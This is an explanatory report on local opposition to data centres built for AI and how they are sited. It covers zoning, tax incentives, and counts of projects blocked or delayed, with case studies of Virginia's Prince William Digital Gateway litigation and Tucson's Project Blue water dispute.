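# Local opposition to data centres, and whether people who do not use AI should have a say in where they go

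## What a data centre takes from a place, and who decides where it goes

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, housing computers that store, process and send data. Email, websites, film streaming and online shopping all run on them. Companies are now building more and much larger data centres, largely to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2025, growing numbers of residents near proposed sites have opposed them over land, water, noise, exhaust and electricity bills. The best-documented disputes are in the United States, but there are similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. Much of the argument is about the effects of particular buildings, but it is also about who is entitled to decide where they go, and whether people who do not use AI should have a say.

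### Parts and size

Inside the building, rows of metal racks hold the computers, or servers. These contain processors for general tasks and graphics processing units for the heavy mathematics of generative AI, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research body in New York State. High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity to a substation, a fenced yard of transformers that lower the voltage for use on the site. If the supply fails, batteries take over at once, followed by diesel generators. One data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, has 245 generators, according to Wiseman (2026), writing for the Center for Energy Law and Policy at Pennsylvania State University. Data centres have generally bought their power from the local electric utility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026), but some now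 have gas turbines on site and draw little or nothing from the grid.

The servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so a data centre also needs a large cooling system. According to Wiseman, servers use about half of a data centre's energy and cooling uses most of the rest, though newer equipment is changing these shares. Air conditioning uses a lot of electricity, while evaporative towers use less electricity but more water. Many AI data centres pipe a liquid straight to the chips or submerge the servers in it. Because cooling methods vary, two sites of the same size can need very different amounts of water.

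The size of a data centre is usually given in megawatts (MW), here meaning the electricity it can draw at one moment. One megawatt from a power station that runs continuously supplies roughly 400 to 600 American homes. Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, had around 340 of them on just over 7,200 acres at the end of 2024, and together they used about 5,050 MW, according to the property news service Bisnow. That is an average of about 15 MW and 21 acres each. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, one of the largest now planned, will occupy about 3,650 acres and is designed for up to 5,000 MW of computing. This one campus could use about as much electricity as all of Virginia's data centres did together, on about half the land. That is about a fifth of what all of Louisiana's power plants can produce at the summer peak.

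Hyperion is an extreme case even among hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, which developers build for a single big technology company and which often draw 100 MW or more. A more ordinary recent proposal, in Wake County, North Carolina, was for six buildings about 70 feet high on 190 acres, with a demand of 250 MW. New sites are larger and more often rural. Wiseman cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 87 per cent of existing American data centres are in urban areas, while 67 per cent of planned ones are in rural areas. Many places now receiving proposals have never dealt with one before.

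### From land option to construction

Local governments in the United States use zoning, the rules on how land may be used, to control whether and where a company may build a data centre. States regulate utilities, the rates they charge and the routes of new power lines, and share control of air and water pollution with the federal government. States also decide how much zoning power a county or town has. West Virginia has used that authority to prevent local governments from controlling where companies build data centres that the state certifies as "high impact".

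The process usually starts with land. Data centres mainly need power and large, flat sites, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. A developer who finds a suitable site often buys an option on it. For a fee, the landowner agrees to sell at a fixed price if the developer asks by a certain date. The developer doesn't have to buy, so options are a cheap way to hold several sites at once.

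At about the same time, the developer approaches local officials and may ask them to sign a nondisclosure agreement, in which they promise to keep certain facts private, such as the name of the company that will use the site. Developers do this because a landowner who learns that the buyer is a technology giant can ask for more money, and a rival can bid for the same land or power. But the agreement can also prevent officials from discussing a project with their constituents before voting on it. NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026), which drew on dozens of interviews in places with disputes, found that such agreements had made residents more suspicious. Some states now restrict these agreements, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

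The developer also has to secure electricity. The utility first studies whether its network can carry the load, then takes an application for a connection, works out which lines and substations to add, and negotiates a service contract. That contract may require the customer to pay a minimum bill or help pay for the new equipment. Associated General Contractors of America's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a builders' trade guide, puts utility coordination and construction of the equipment at 24 to 60 months or more in many cases. JLARC found that the data centre itself usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. A developer who waited for a zoning vote before going to the utility could lose years, which is one reason so much happens before the public hears anything.

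States and local governments both offer data centres tax incentives. Many states exempt them from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and generators, and a company that meets the conditions gets the exemption wherever in the state it builds. Virginia's exemption saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Counties and towns may also reduce property tax, either through a lower general rate on computer equipment or through a deal for one project. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, an advocacy toolkit that favours restrictions, cites research by the subsidy monitor Good Jobs First which found that the few states that have calculated their return lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar they forgo in sales tax. The calculation depends heavily on how many data centres would have come without the exemption. Companies told JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission,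 that the exemption was an important factor in where they build, but they have an interest in saying so. JLARC also found that most of the states competing with Virginia offer something similar, which makes it hard for any one of them to stop.

The project normally becomes public at the next step, when the developer applies for a rezoning (a change in what the rules allow on the land) or a special permit. The local government must then announce a hearing, and most residents first hear of the data centre from that announcement or a news story about it. By this time the landowner has usually signed an option and the utility has begun its studies. Officials may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and a tax deal may be under discussion or already settled. The elected board can still refuse permission to build, but residents may have only weeks to study a plan that the developer, the utility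 and perhaps their own representatives have worked on for a year or more.

Residents can speak at the hearing, and officials have to listen but don't have to agree. Commonly, an appointed planning or zoning commission gives its advice first, and then an elected council or board decides. The two can disagree. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later, according to *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a survey of disputes up to March 2025 by Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Some developers give up before the vote. The company behind the Wake County proposal withdrew its applications after protests and petitions, although it blamed changes to the zoning ordinance, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Data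 center hate is snowballing*.

Where zoning rules already allow a data centre, the developer may build by right, without a vote, subject to technical checks. A developer may still have this option after local opposition defeats its first proposal. In Henrico County, Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a proposal for a 50 MW data centre in November 2024, after residents and county staff raised concerns about noise and appearance. Three months later it proposed a building a third of the size, farther from homes, on a part of the property that needed no rezoning. The neighbours had obtained a better design, but the county could no longer block the project by refusing to rezone the land.

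Approving a site may also leave the power lines undecided. In October 2024, officials in Powhatan County, Virginia, voted three to two to approve a 300 MW campus. The utility still had to build a substation and power lines, which could start a second dispute with different neighbours.

Residents and local governments have started to act earlier in this sequence. Rogelberg quotes Data Center Watch's finding that in some places "the mere rumor of a data center was enough to trigger organized resistance". Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium on data centre development in August 2026. It had received no proposal, but developers had approached neighbouring communities. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, has stopped new data centre construction for 18 months while officials write rules. Such a moratorium lets the public debate happen before a developer makes private preparations, and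 a developer who arrives later at least knows the terms.

### What the host place gains and what residents fear

Tax revenue is the main lasting gain from a data centre. In the five Virginia localities with relatively mature data centre markets, JLARC found that the industry supplied from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent of local revenue, depending on the number of data centres and the tax rates. The money can pay for services or let a county lower other taxes, and NPR found places where land taxes had fallen. Construction may employ about 1,500 workers on site at its peak, but only for a short time. Once it opens, a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them on contract. JLARC credited the industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of Virginia's economic output a year, mostly from construction. A county that hosts one building can therefore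 expect to gain more from taxes than from jobs, and a generous tax reduction gives away the larger part of the benefit.

Residents most often object to higher utility bills, water consumption, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space, according to Data Center Watch. They also worry about diesel exhaust, lights at night, and the change from farmland to an industrial district. Most of these effects are strongest near the site, but higher electricity rates affect every customer of the utility. JLARC considered data centres largely incompatible with housing and found that a third of Virginia's are near residential areas, partly because some local rules had not classed them as industrial. It was less worried about exhaust because backup generators run mostly for maintenance and produced less than 4 per cent of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxides. That finding is based on regional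 totals and the smaller data centres of 2024, so it is less reassuring for people who live beside a campus with its own gas turbines. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NPR that the opposition also reflects fears that AI will take jobs or even eliminate humanity, and a feeling that people have lost control over the technology.

### How many projects opposition has stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, in 49 states, by the end of March.

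"Blocked or delayed" combines two different outcomes. Data Center Watch classes a project as blocked when the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and as delayed when the timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. The public summary for early 2026 gives only the combined total. The earlier survey separated them, with $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed. One withdrawn project in Arizona accounted for $14 billion of the blocked total, and its developer, Tract, announced a similar one in the same area three months later, with the mayor's support. The delayed list included the Fort Worth and Powhatan projects, which had both by then won the zoning votes they needed. Data Center Watch warns against crediting opposition alone, and Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, lists power constraints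 and shortages of grid equipment alongside opposition as causes of delay.

The count fell in the following quarter, April to June 2026, to 45 affected projects worth $68 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of groups had almost stopped growing, at 843, but the affected projects were still equivalent to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch had begun to track in that period. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that another tracker, Relae, which counts only cancellations, found 16 from July to September, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of these projects and stopped four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

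The sixteen cancellations in a quarter were a small share of all projects. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, mapped 539 planned sites and 181 under construction in October 2026, so the cancellations came to about 3 per cent of planned sites, or nearer 1 per cent of Pew's broader count of more than 1,500 sites in development. More than 300 local moratoriums had not stopped the national expansion either. Opposition has stopped some projects, but it has so far had much less effect on how much the industry builds.

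### Standing, and people who do not use AI

The number of opponents does not settle whether they are entitled to take part in the decision, a question people often put in terms of "standing". Legal standing is the right to bring a case, which a court grants only to people with a sufficient stake in the outcome, such as a neighbour whose property a rezoning would harm. Moral or political standing is a claim to be heard, to vote or, at its strongest, to be able to refuse. A person can have either kind without the other. A household forty miles from a site may have a good claim to be heard about who pays for the new power lines, but little chance of persuading a court that the rezoning harms it. A speculator who owns the adjoining field may be able to sue even if their moral claim is weak.

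Here, a non-user is someone who does not knowingly use AI tools, by choice or for lack of access. The definition includes "knowingly" because companies build AI into search engines, telephones and customer service, where people encounter it without asking for it. Almost all non-users still use data centres, for instance when they send email or stream films. Their complaint that a project serves other people is therefore stronger against a campus built to train AI models than against a data centre that handles a mix of ordinary work. People do not have to say whether they use AI before speaking at an American zoning hearing.

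## Land use and the right to sue: the Digital Gateway in Virginia

The Prince William Digital Gateway was a plan for up to 37 data centres in a rural part of Prince William County, Virginia, beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two American Civil War battles. With over 22 million square feet of buildings on more than 2,100 acres, it would have been the largest data centre corridor in the world, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026). The site was equal to more than a quarter of the land occupied by all of Virginia's data centres at the end of 2024. The county approved the plan in December 2023. Neighbours sued, and two courts found the approvals invalid because the county had not advertised the public hearing properly. The last developer gave up on the plan in July 2026.

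### From farmland to a 27-hour hearing

The land lies along Pageland Lane, near Gainesville, and the county had zoned it for agriculture. Developers signed sale agreements with nearly 100 local landowners to assemble the site, according to WTOP News' *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026).

The project needed two kinds of approval. The first was an amendment to the county's comprehensive plan, which describes how the county expects its land to develop. The plan guides later zoning decisions but does not change what an owner may build. The Board of County Supervisors, the county's elected governing body, began work on the amendment in July 2021 and adopted it on 1 November 2022, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the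 vote followed an all-night hearing and split along party lines.

The second was the rezoning itself, in three parts. Compass Datacenters planned to build on the largest tract, 884 acres in the middle, with most buildings limited to 85 feet tall. QTS, another data centre operator, planned to use 534 acres to the north and 342 acres to the south. The three rezonings covered 1,760 acres, somewhat less than the area in the plan amendment. In November 2023, the county's planning commission recommended refusing all three. County staff gave the same advice, partly because the developers had not submitted the buildings' exact footprints, according to Judge Stuart Raphael's opinion for the appeal court in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley* (2026).

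The supervisors opened their hearing on 12 December 2023. Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone it until the county had given proper public notice, which he said would avoid a lawsuit. The motion failed by five votes to three. The board then heard about six hours of presentations and more than 17 hours of public comment. During the night the developers submitted revised proffers, the binding promises that a developer attaches to a rezoning, and staff told the board they had not been able to examine them thoroughly. A motion to refuse the rezonings failed on a four–four tie. A motion to approve them then passed by four votes to three, with one abstention, and the meeting ended 27 hours after it began. The chair, Ann Wheeler, cast the deciding vote in the last weeks of her term. At least one supervisor suggested the board was hurrying so that Wheeler could take part.

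### The arguments over the land

County officials estimated the data centres would bring in $400 million a year in tax. QTS said the project would have brought tens of billions of dollars in investment and thousands of jobs. The jobs figure is plausible even without counting construction jobs. At the staffing level JLARC found in a typical data centre, 22 million square feet would employ about 4,400 people, although very large buildings may need fewer workers per square foot.

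The landowners who had agreed to sell also had a strong interest in approval. Land is usually worth much more to a data centre developer than to a farmer, and these owners lost that gain when the project failed. Potomac Local News reported that the contracts had kept more than 90 of them waiting since 2022, including entire neighbourhoods along Pageland Lane. People just outside the boundary would have lived beside the buildings without receiving any money from the sales.

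Many of those neighbours had moved there for the countryside. Jeffrey Jensen, who keeps 25 beehives, told the trial court that he and his wife had come in 2008 to retire in "a protected rural area". Michael Donegan said that his family could see for miles from their backyard and expected data centres to spoil the view. The American Battlefield Trust objected to a complex of this size beside the Manassas park. A satellite image in Piedmont Environmental Council's *In Major Win, Massive ‘Digital Gateway’ Data Center Project Has Been Halted* shows that the land also borders Conway Robinson State Forest. The developers had studied how the buildings would affect views from the battlefield, but nobody had done the same for the nearest neighbourhoods. Weir apologised to their residents for this at the hearing.

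Data centres on this scale also need substations and high-voltage lines, and the trial judge counted intrusion from power lines among the likely harms to neighbours. Nearly all the residents who testified expected their homes to lose value, but the evidence for this was thin. In an earlier complaint, the local homeowners' association said it knew of two potential buyers who had chosen another community because of the plan. The appeal court did not rely on that complaint, but it accepted that a buyer would reasonably offer less for a house beside a data centre. J. Chapman Petersen, a lawyer for some of the opponents, told The Washington Times that data centres belong only in industrial areas. This is an objection to the site, and it would apply equally to a large warehouse or factory.

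### The lawsuits and the end of the project

Residents first sued over the 2022 plan amendment. The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and several neighbours argued that state law required the supervisors to "listen to and consider" comments at the hearing. The Court of Appeals of Virginia rejected that argument in July 2025, and the state Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Residents therefore had a right to speak but no way to make the supervisors pay attention. The association sharply criticised the decision, according to Potomac Local News' *Court Ruling Draws Fire from Oak Valley HOA Over Ignored Citizen Input* (2025).

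The suits that succeeded challenged the rezonings on the narrower ground that the county had broken the rules for advertising the hearing. The Oak Valley association and 11 other landowners filed one suit, and the American Battlefield Trust and a group of landowners filed the other, both within the 30 days that state law allows. One judge dismissed the Trust's case without a trial in October 2024. Another judge, Kimberly Irving, held a five-day trial in the Oak Valley case in June 2025 and ruled in August that all three rezonings were void. On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeals unanimously upheld Irving's decision and reversed the dismissal of the Trust's case.

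On 14 April the county supervisors voted unanimously not to appeal (Boleman, 2026, *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*). By then the county had spent $1.72 million on the litigation (The Washington Times, 2026). Compass also withdrew in April. QTS continued alone to the Virginia Supreme Court, but on 2 July it dropped its appeal and ended the project.

### How the county broke the notice rules

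Virginia allows a county to advertise a proposed rezoning in a newspaper without printing the full text, as long as the advertisement lists where people can read it. In December 2023, state law required at least two advertisements, with at least six days between them, and the first could appear no more than 14 days before the vote. Prince William County's zoning ordinance also required the hearing to be at least five days after the second advertisement. The state had recently dropped that rule, but the county had not yet updated its ordinance.

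The county planned to advertise in The Washington Post on 28 November and 5 December, which would have met every deadline. The board's clerk sent the request on 20 November. The newspaper replied that the clerk had to confirm it by 3 p.m. the next day, but the clerk did not, and the first advertisement never ran. The county kept the hearing date and published three advertisements closer to it, none of which met all the requirements.

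| Advertisement | Days before the hearing | Could people read the proposed ordinances? | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | 10 | No | The text was not available until 7 December |
| 5 December | 7 | No | The text was not available, and only three days had passed since the first advertisement |
| 9 December | 3 | Yes | It ran too close to the hearing, and no earlier valid advertisement had appeared |

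One witness, Kara Klaas, took the first advertisement to the clerk's office on 4 December and asked for the documents it mentioned. Staff said the documents would not be available for another three days.

The county and the developers blamed the newspaper. State law excuses a county when a newspaper fails to print a correct and timely request, but the court held that this applies only when the newspaper is at fault. The county and the developers also argued that the county only had to tell people where the text would eventually be. Raphael rejected this because it would let a board's chair withhold a proposal until the day before the vote. Property industry groups added that it would be absurd to penalise a county for publishing more advertisements than the law required. Raphael saw some logic in that, but the court did not need to settle the point because the third advertisement had other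 defects.

These small mistakes had a large effect because, under Virginia law, a county board has the power to pass a zoning ordinance only if it completes the steps the state prescribes. If it misses one, the ordinance is void *ab initio*, meaning that it never had legal force. The opponents therefore did not have to prove that proper notice would have changed the result, though it might have, since the vote was four to three and the chair was about to leave office.

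This rule is harsh, because missing a deadline by one day can undo months of work by officials and developers. Raphael acknowledged this but pointed out that the legislature had set exact requirements, knowing that courts would void ordinances that broke them. For some other decisions, such as abandoning a minor road, the legislature requires only substantial compliance. It has since removed the six-day gap, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026). The timing of the first two advertisements would probably be acceptable today, but the missing text would still be a problem under the court's reading.

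### Why people who attended could still sue

Several of the people who sued had clearly known about the hearing, and three had spoken at it. The county and the developers argued that these plaintiffs had lost nothing and should not be able to complain.

Virginia law has separate rules for newspaper advertisements, which inform the public, and for letters to the owners of affected and adjoining land. A landowner who attends the hearing cannot later object that they received no letter. Irving thought the same rule applied to the advertisements, and voided the rezonings only because three of the neighbours had not known about the hearing. The Court of Appeals reached the same result for a broader reason. It held that the advertisements protect the whole community's chance to take part, so one person's attendance does not make up for a failure to tell everyone else. Otherwise, Raphael wrote,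 a resident who knew about the hearing might be unable to challenge a county that had not advertised at all.

The difference mattered for the southern tract because the only person in the suit who lived near it, Stephanie Chartrand, had spoken at the hearing. If she had lost the right to object by attending, the Oak Valley suit could not have overturned that rezoning.

### Virginia's two-part test for standing

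The neighbours also had to show legal standing. Virginia's courts apply a two-part test to anyone who challenges a zoning decision about land they do not own.

The first part requires the person to own or occupy property within or close to the land in question. The court did not set a maximum distance, but it had accepted neighbours within 2,000 feet in the earlier suit. Cameron Rohrer lived 130 feet from the Compass tract and Donegan 1,820 feet. Chartrand was 986 feet from the southern tract, and Jose Medina about 1,300 feet from the northern one. Closeness to each tract counted separately because the board had passed three ordinances. Irving had let anyone near one tract challenge all three ordinances, which the Court of Appeals said was a mistake. The suit survived because at least one person qualified for each tract.

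The second part is harm of a kind that the general public does not suffer. It need not have happened yet. Rohrer's wife taught their six children at home, where they would hear the construction and cooling equipment all day, and the family drank from a well that runoff might pollute. Medina kept two polo horses that were sensitive to noise. Gabrielle Pyle feared that the sound would stop her autistic son from using the family's outdoor pool, one of his few pleasures. The developers replied that they had promised to limit the noise at nearby homes, but the limits did not cover construction and, by the developers' own figures, were far above the usual level in woodland. The harm can be modest. In an earlier case about a gas pipeline, the same court found it enough that a resident would lose the use of a driveway during working hours for up to a week.

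Neither part of the test depends on whether a person uses AI or any other service the data centre provides. Donegan had installed and run data centres during 23 years in the US Army, and that experience helped him explain to the court how loud their cooling systems and generators could be. Someone who had never used a computer would have had the same right to sue if they had lived in his house.

The test excludes most of the people who might object. Someone who lives 20 miles away and often visits the battlefield is too far from the site. A customer whose electricity bill rises along with everyone else's has suffered a real loss, but not a distinctive one. Someone who opposes AI itself and lives nowhere near the site fails both parts. The test therefore makes it easier to sue over concentrated local harms than over widely spread costs, even if those costs are larger in total.

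People without the right to sue can still benefit from someone else's case. A court needs only one qualified person to consider a challenge, and if it voids an ordinance, the ordinance is void for everybody. Distant opponents therefore depend on finding a neighbour who is willing to sue within 30 days and can describe a specific harm. Speaking at the hearing is not enough to qualify. Roger Yackel spoke, but Irving removed him from the case because he presented no evidence at trial.

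Williams Mullen advises developers to assume that opponents of a large project will pass the test, but passing it does not mean they will win. The Court of Appeals of Virginia upheld the dismissal of a suit by William Caparoula and other neighbours against another Prince William rezoning, of about 270 acres for data centres.

### The question the court left to the county

Raphael wrote that judges should not take sides in the debate over data centres and must apply the advertising rules the same way to any project. The court did not decide whether the Digital Gateway was a good use of the land. If the board had published two correct advertisements and made the text available, the objections about views, the battlefield and house prices would not have been enough to win this case.

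The supervisors could also have advertised again and held another vote, but they did not, at least partly for political reasons. The courts had held up construction long enough for a different board to make the decision. Since 2023 voters had elected supervisors who were concerned about the project and how the county had approved it, according to the American Battlefield Trust. On 7 July 2026, five days after QTS withdrew, the board unanimously refused a plan amendment for a separate data centre development of nearly 2,000 acres, as WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026) reported.

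### Botetourt and Loudoun counties

In November 2026 a judge applied similar reasoning to a Google data centre in Botetourt County, in western Virginia. On 24 June 2025 the county's supervisors had met in private for more than an hour. The chair then introduced "walk-on item number one", a performance agreement for the data centre, and the supervisors approved it unanimously without discussion. Robert Dallas, who owns adjoining land that contains the headwaters of Tinker Creek, sued (Graham, 2026, *Judge orders halt to construction on Google data center in Botetourt County*).

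Judge Michael Doucette ruled on 23 November that the board had broken Virginia's open-meetings law, according to All Virginia News' *Botetourt board closed session on Greenfield land, secret businesses before deal vote* (2026). The supervisors' private discussion was not recorded, but the judge was convinced by circumstantial evidence that they had agreed to the deal there. The public vote did not fix this, because the board had not told people what it was voting on. The judge declared the board's actions on the data centre that day void from the beginning, ordered the county to undo everything it had since done under the agreement, and barred the developer, Helio Capital LLC, from building under it. Google paused the project, as Lutz (2026) reported in *Google paused data centers in Belgium and Virginia in the same week*. As in Prince William, the county may try again. The judge said the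 county's remedy was to hold a public hearing that follows the law.

The Botetourt board's failure was more serious than a missed newspaper deadline, because the board settled the agreement before the public had any chance to influence it. Prince William's residents had at least known roughly what their supervisors were considering, and hundreds of pages of argument about advertising dates could seem remote from their concerns.

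Two companies are suing Loudoun County, also in Virginia, for refusing their applications, according to Voltgrid News' *Loudoun County Sued for $334M Over Data Center, Substation Denials* (2026). Quantum Park LLC wants $184 million because the county's supervisors voted seven to two in October 2026 against letting it build on more of an approved campus. Ox LLC wants $160 million because they refused what appears to be a substation in September. The supervisors said the projects did not fit the county's plan and would add to the strain on the electricity grid. The suits do not challenge the 12-month pause on data centre approvals that the county adopted on 17 November, after both refusals.

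A company that owns the land does not have to pass the two-part test that the Oak Valley neighbours faced, because the test applies only to people without an ownership interest in it. It can also ask for a large sum. Kristen Umstattd, a Loudoun supervisor who had voted against the October refusal, told constituents that if both companies won in full, the cost would equal a 20 per cent rise in their property tax bills. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

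## Water: Project Blue in Tucson, Arizona

Project Blue is a data centre campus that a developer, Beale Infrastructure, is building on 290 acres just outside the desert city of Tucson. Beale originally planned to cool it with the city's water. In August 2025, after weeks of protest, the city council unanimously refused to bring the land inside the city limits and ended negotiations. Beale switched to air cooling and went ahead under Pima County's rules. The first phase could be complete by the end of 2028, according to *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026).

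### How data centres use water

In evaporative cooling, pumps carry water warmed by the servers to a tower, where some of it evaporates and removes heat. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates, and also drains off some of the rest because minerals build up in it. A closed-loop system circulates the same water or other coolant through sealed pipes. In an air-cooled design, the coolant loses its heat to the outdoor air, with the help of fans and often refrigeration. Some data centres connect the closed loop to an evaporative tower instead, so a site described as "closed loop" may still use a lot of water.

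Air cooling needs more electricity because it uses fans and refrigeration instead of evaporation. According to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), evaporative cooling would cut electricity demand at the summer peak by 25 to 35 per cent, compared with dry cooling, at one technology company's planned campuses in Louisiana. The difference can be smaller, as in a 2022 comparison of two data centres near Phoenix that Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and a co-author of the paper, pointed out to This Is Tucson, a local news site. The air-cooled centre was almost 13 per cent less energy-efficient but about 66 per cent more water-efficient.

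Generating the extra electricity may also take water. Gas, coal and nuclear plants need much more than solar panels or wind turbines. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the water research group Pacific Institute, cites estimates that data centres consume 2.4 to 12 times as much water indirectly, mainly at power stations, as they do on site.

Figures for "water use" can measure either withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes from a source, or consumption, which is the part that does not return to it, usually because it evaporates. Among the data centres for which Cooley and Shimabuku found both figures, the typical one consumed 74 per cent of what it withdrew. The average for American public water supplies is about 12 per cent, since most of the water that goes down a household drain ends up back in a river or aquifer.

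The type of water a data centre uses also matters. Potable water is clean enough to drink, while reclaimed water is treated wastewater that a city can supply for irrigation or industry. Potable water made up 76 per cent of the water withdrawn by the 65 data centres in Cooley and Shimabuku's study. Using reclaimed water spares the drinking supply, but a desert city may have other uses for it. Tucson stores some of its reclaimed water underground and releases some into the Santa Cruz River, where it supports wildlife habitat.

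### The proposal

On 17 June 2025, Pima County's supervisors rezoned the 290 acres to allow data centres and agreed to sell the land to the developer, Beale. AZ Water Agenda reported a price of about $20 million. The sale depended on Tucson annexing the land, because Beale needed the city's approval for its water supply.

Most residents knew very little about the project at this point. Confidentiality agreements kept even the expected water use secret until mid-July. The city's fact sheet did not name the company that would use the site, but a 2023 county memo had identified it as Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Councillors also had trouble getting information. Nikki Lee, whose ward was next to the site, wrote in the newsletter *TL;DR* that the project team had declined to share specifics through government email.

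The fact sheet, City of Tucson's *Project Blue* (2025), set out the plan for water. The first phase would use drinking water for cooling for up to two years. Beale would meanwhile build an 18-mile pipeline to bring reclaimed water to the site, along with a 30-acre basin where water could soak into the aquifer. It would pay the $100 million cost and then give both to the city. The pipeline would be large enough for other customers, including the city's Los Reales waste site, which was expected to use up to 306 acre-feet of drinking water a year. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep, about 1.23 million litres or 326,000 gallons.)

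Beale also promised that the project would be "water positive", meaning that it would replace more water than it consumed. Beale could do this by buying credits for water stored underground, paying for conservation, or cleaning up contaminated wells. According to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* web page, the draft agreement included a charge of about $750 per acre-foot used, which would pay for replacement water unless Beale supplied its own. The agreement also capped the site's water use, set penalties for exceeding the cap, and let the city cut off the supply. But the replacement water might come from somewhere else or arrive years later, so its value depended on the city checking each replacement project. Many residents doubted that the city could enforce the terms.

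### How much water evaporative cooling could have used

Tucson Electric Power, the local utility, later agreed to supply the first phase with 286 MW. The industry measures water efficiency in litres consumed on site per kilowatt-hour the computers use. Cooley and Shimabuku give an average of 0.36 litres for all American data centres in 2023 and about 1.8 for those built for AI.

A 286 MW load running all year uses about 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours (286,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours). At 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, that is 4.5 billion litres, or about 3,660 acre-feet. The table compares this with the result at the lower national rate and with the city's own estimate. The City of Tucson (2025) told a public meeting that 440 acre-feet a year would supply one Tucson golf course or 1,760 houses. It also said that 1,910 acre-feet would be no more than 1 per cent of the city's total supply,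 which implies a supply of at least 191,000 acre-feet.

| First phase with evaporative cooling | Litres a year | Acre-feet a year | Equivalent in golf courses | Share of the city's total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full load, AI rate (1.8 litres) | 4.5 billion | 3,660 | 8.3 | 1.9% |
| Full load, national average (0.36 litres) | 0.9 billion | 730 | 1.7 | 0.4% |
| City's estimate | 0.54 billion | 440 | 1 | 0.2% |

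The top row is an upper bound for a site with that rate of water use. It is calculated as if all 286 MW powered computers running at full capacity every hour of the year, though some of the power would run the cooling system and lights. The AI rate may also be too high for this site, since the city described data centres as mainly serving cloud computing. But a very hot summer could push the rate up, and none of these figures includes water used at power stations.

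The city's estimate covered only the first phase in an average year. It expected the campus to use 870 acre-feet a year once complete, and 1,910 with a second site the developer was considering. That would have been about 6 per cent of the city's reclaimed water. Even the full proposal would have taken a small share of Tucson's water, but it would have added a large customer to the reclaimed system, which was delivering only 11,000 to 14,000 acre-feet a year.

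### The council's refusal

Hundreds of people attended public meetings in July and early August, many with signs opposing the project. The city expected $97 million in tax from the first phase over ten years, and the developer expected 180 permanent jobs. Opponents were more concerned about water, electricity, air quality and heat.

The day before the council met, Lee told constituents she had learned from Beale that the company had a shortlist of other sites in the area. She concluded that it would build there "regardless of what the City of Tucson decides", and worried that if the council refused, the project would face weaker environmental conditions and would not have to use reclaimed water. On this argument, the city could not prevent the project and could influence it only through annexation.

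On 6 August Councilwoman Karin Uhlich moved to end all negotiations immediately and withdraw the city's plan to annex the land, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The council passed the motion unanimously. Lee said the way companies were building data centres "is not sustainable", according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson city council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025).

Lee's explanation after the vote was mostly about trust. By the time the public had the details, the county had already rezoned the land and agreed to sell it. In a newsletter quoted by This Is Tucson, Lee wrote that residents distrusted the project, government and technology companies, and had "real fears about artificial intelligence". She wrote that they felt they were losing control over changes to society, and that the vote was a rare chance to regain some of it. These fears would have remained even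 if the developer had replaced all the water the project used.

### Air cooling and a new power contract

The refusal did not end the sale, because the buyer waived the annexation condition. Only the buyer could do so, since the condition was there to protect it. On 25 August, less than three weeks after the vote, Beale and Tucson Electric Power asked the state utility regulator to approve the power contract. AZ Luminaria reported that the ten-year agreement included minimum monthly bills, and the utility said it was obliged to serve new customers in its area. The regulator approved the contract four to one in December, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*.

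Beale also told the county that it would use a closed-loop, air-cooled system, which would need no water for industrial cooling once the pipes were full. Councilman Kevin Dahl had earlier asked whether water was the only way to cool the site and was told it was, according to Tucson Agenda's *RIP Project Blue*. The refusal seems to have made the developer reconsider an option it had ruled out. Beale said the new design would draw no more power from the grid but would leave less for computing, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The same amount of computing would therefore need a larger power supply.

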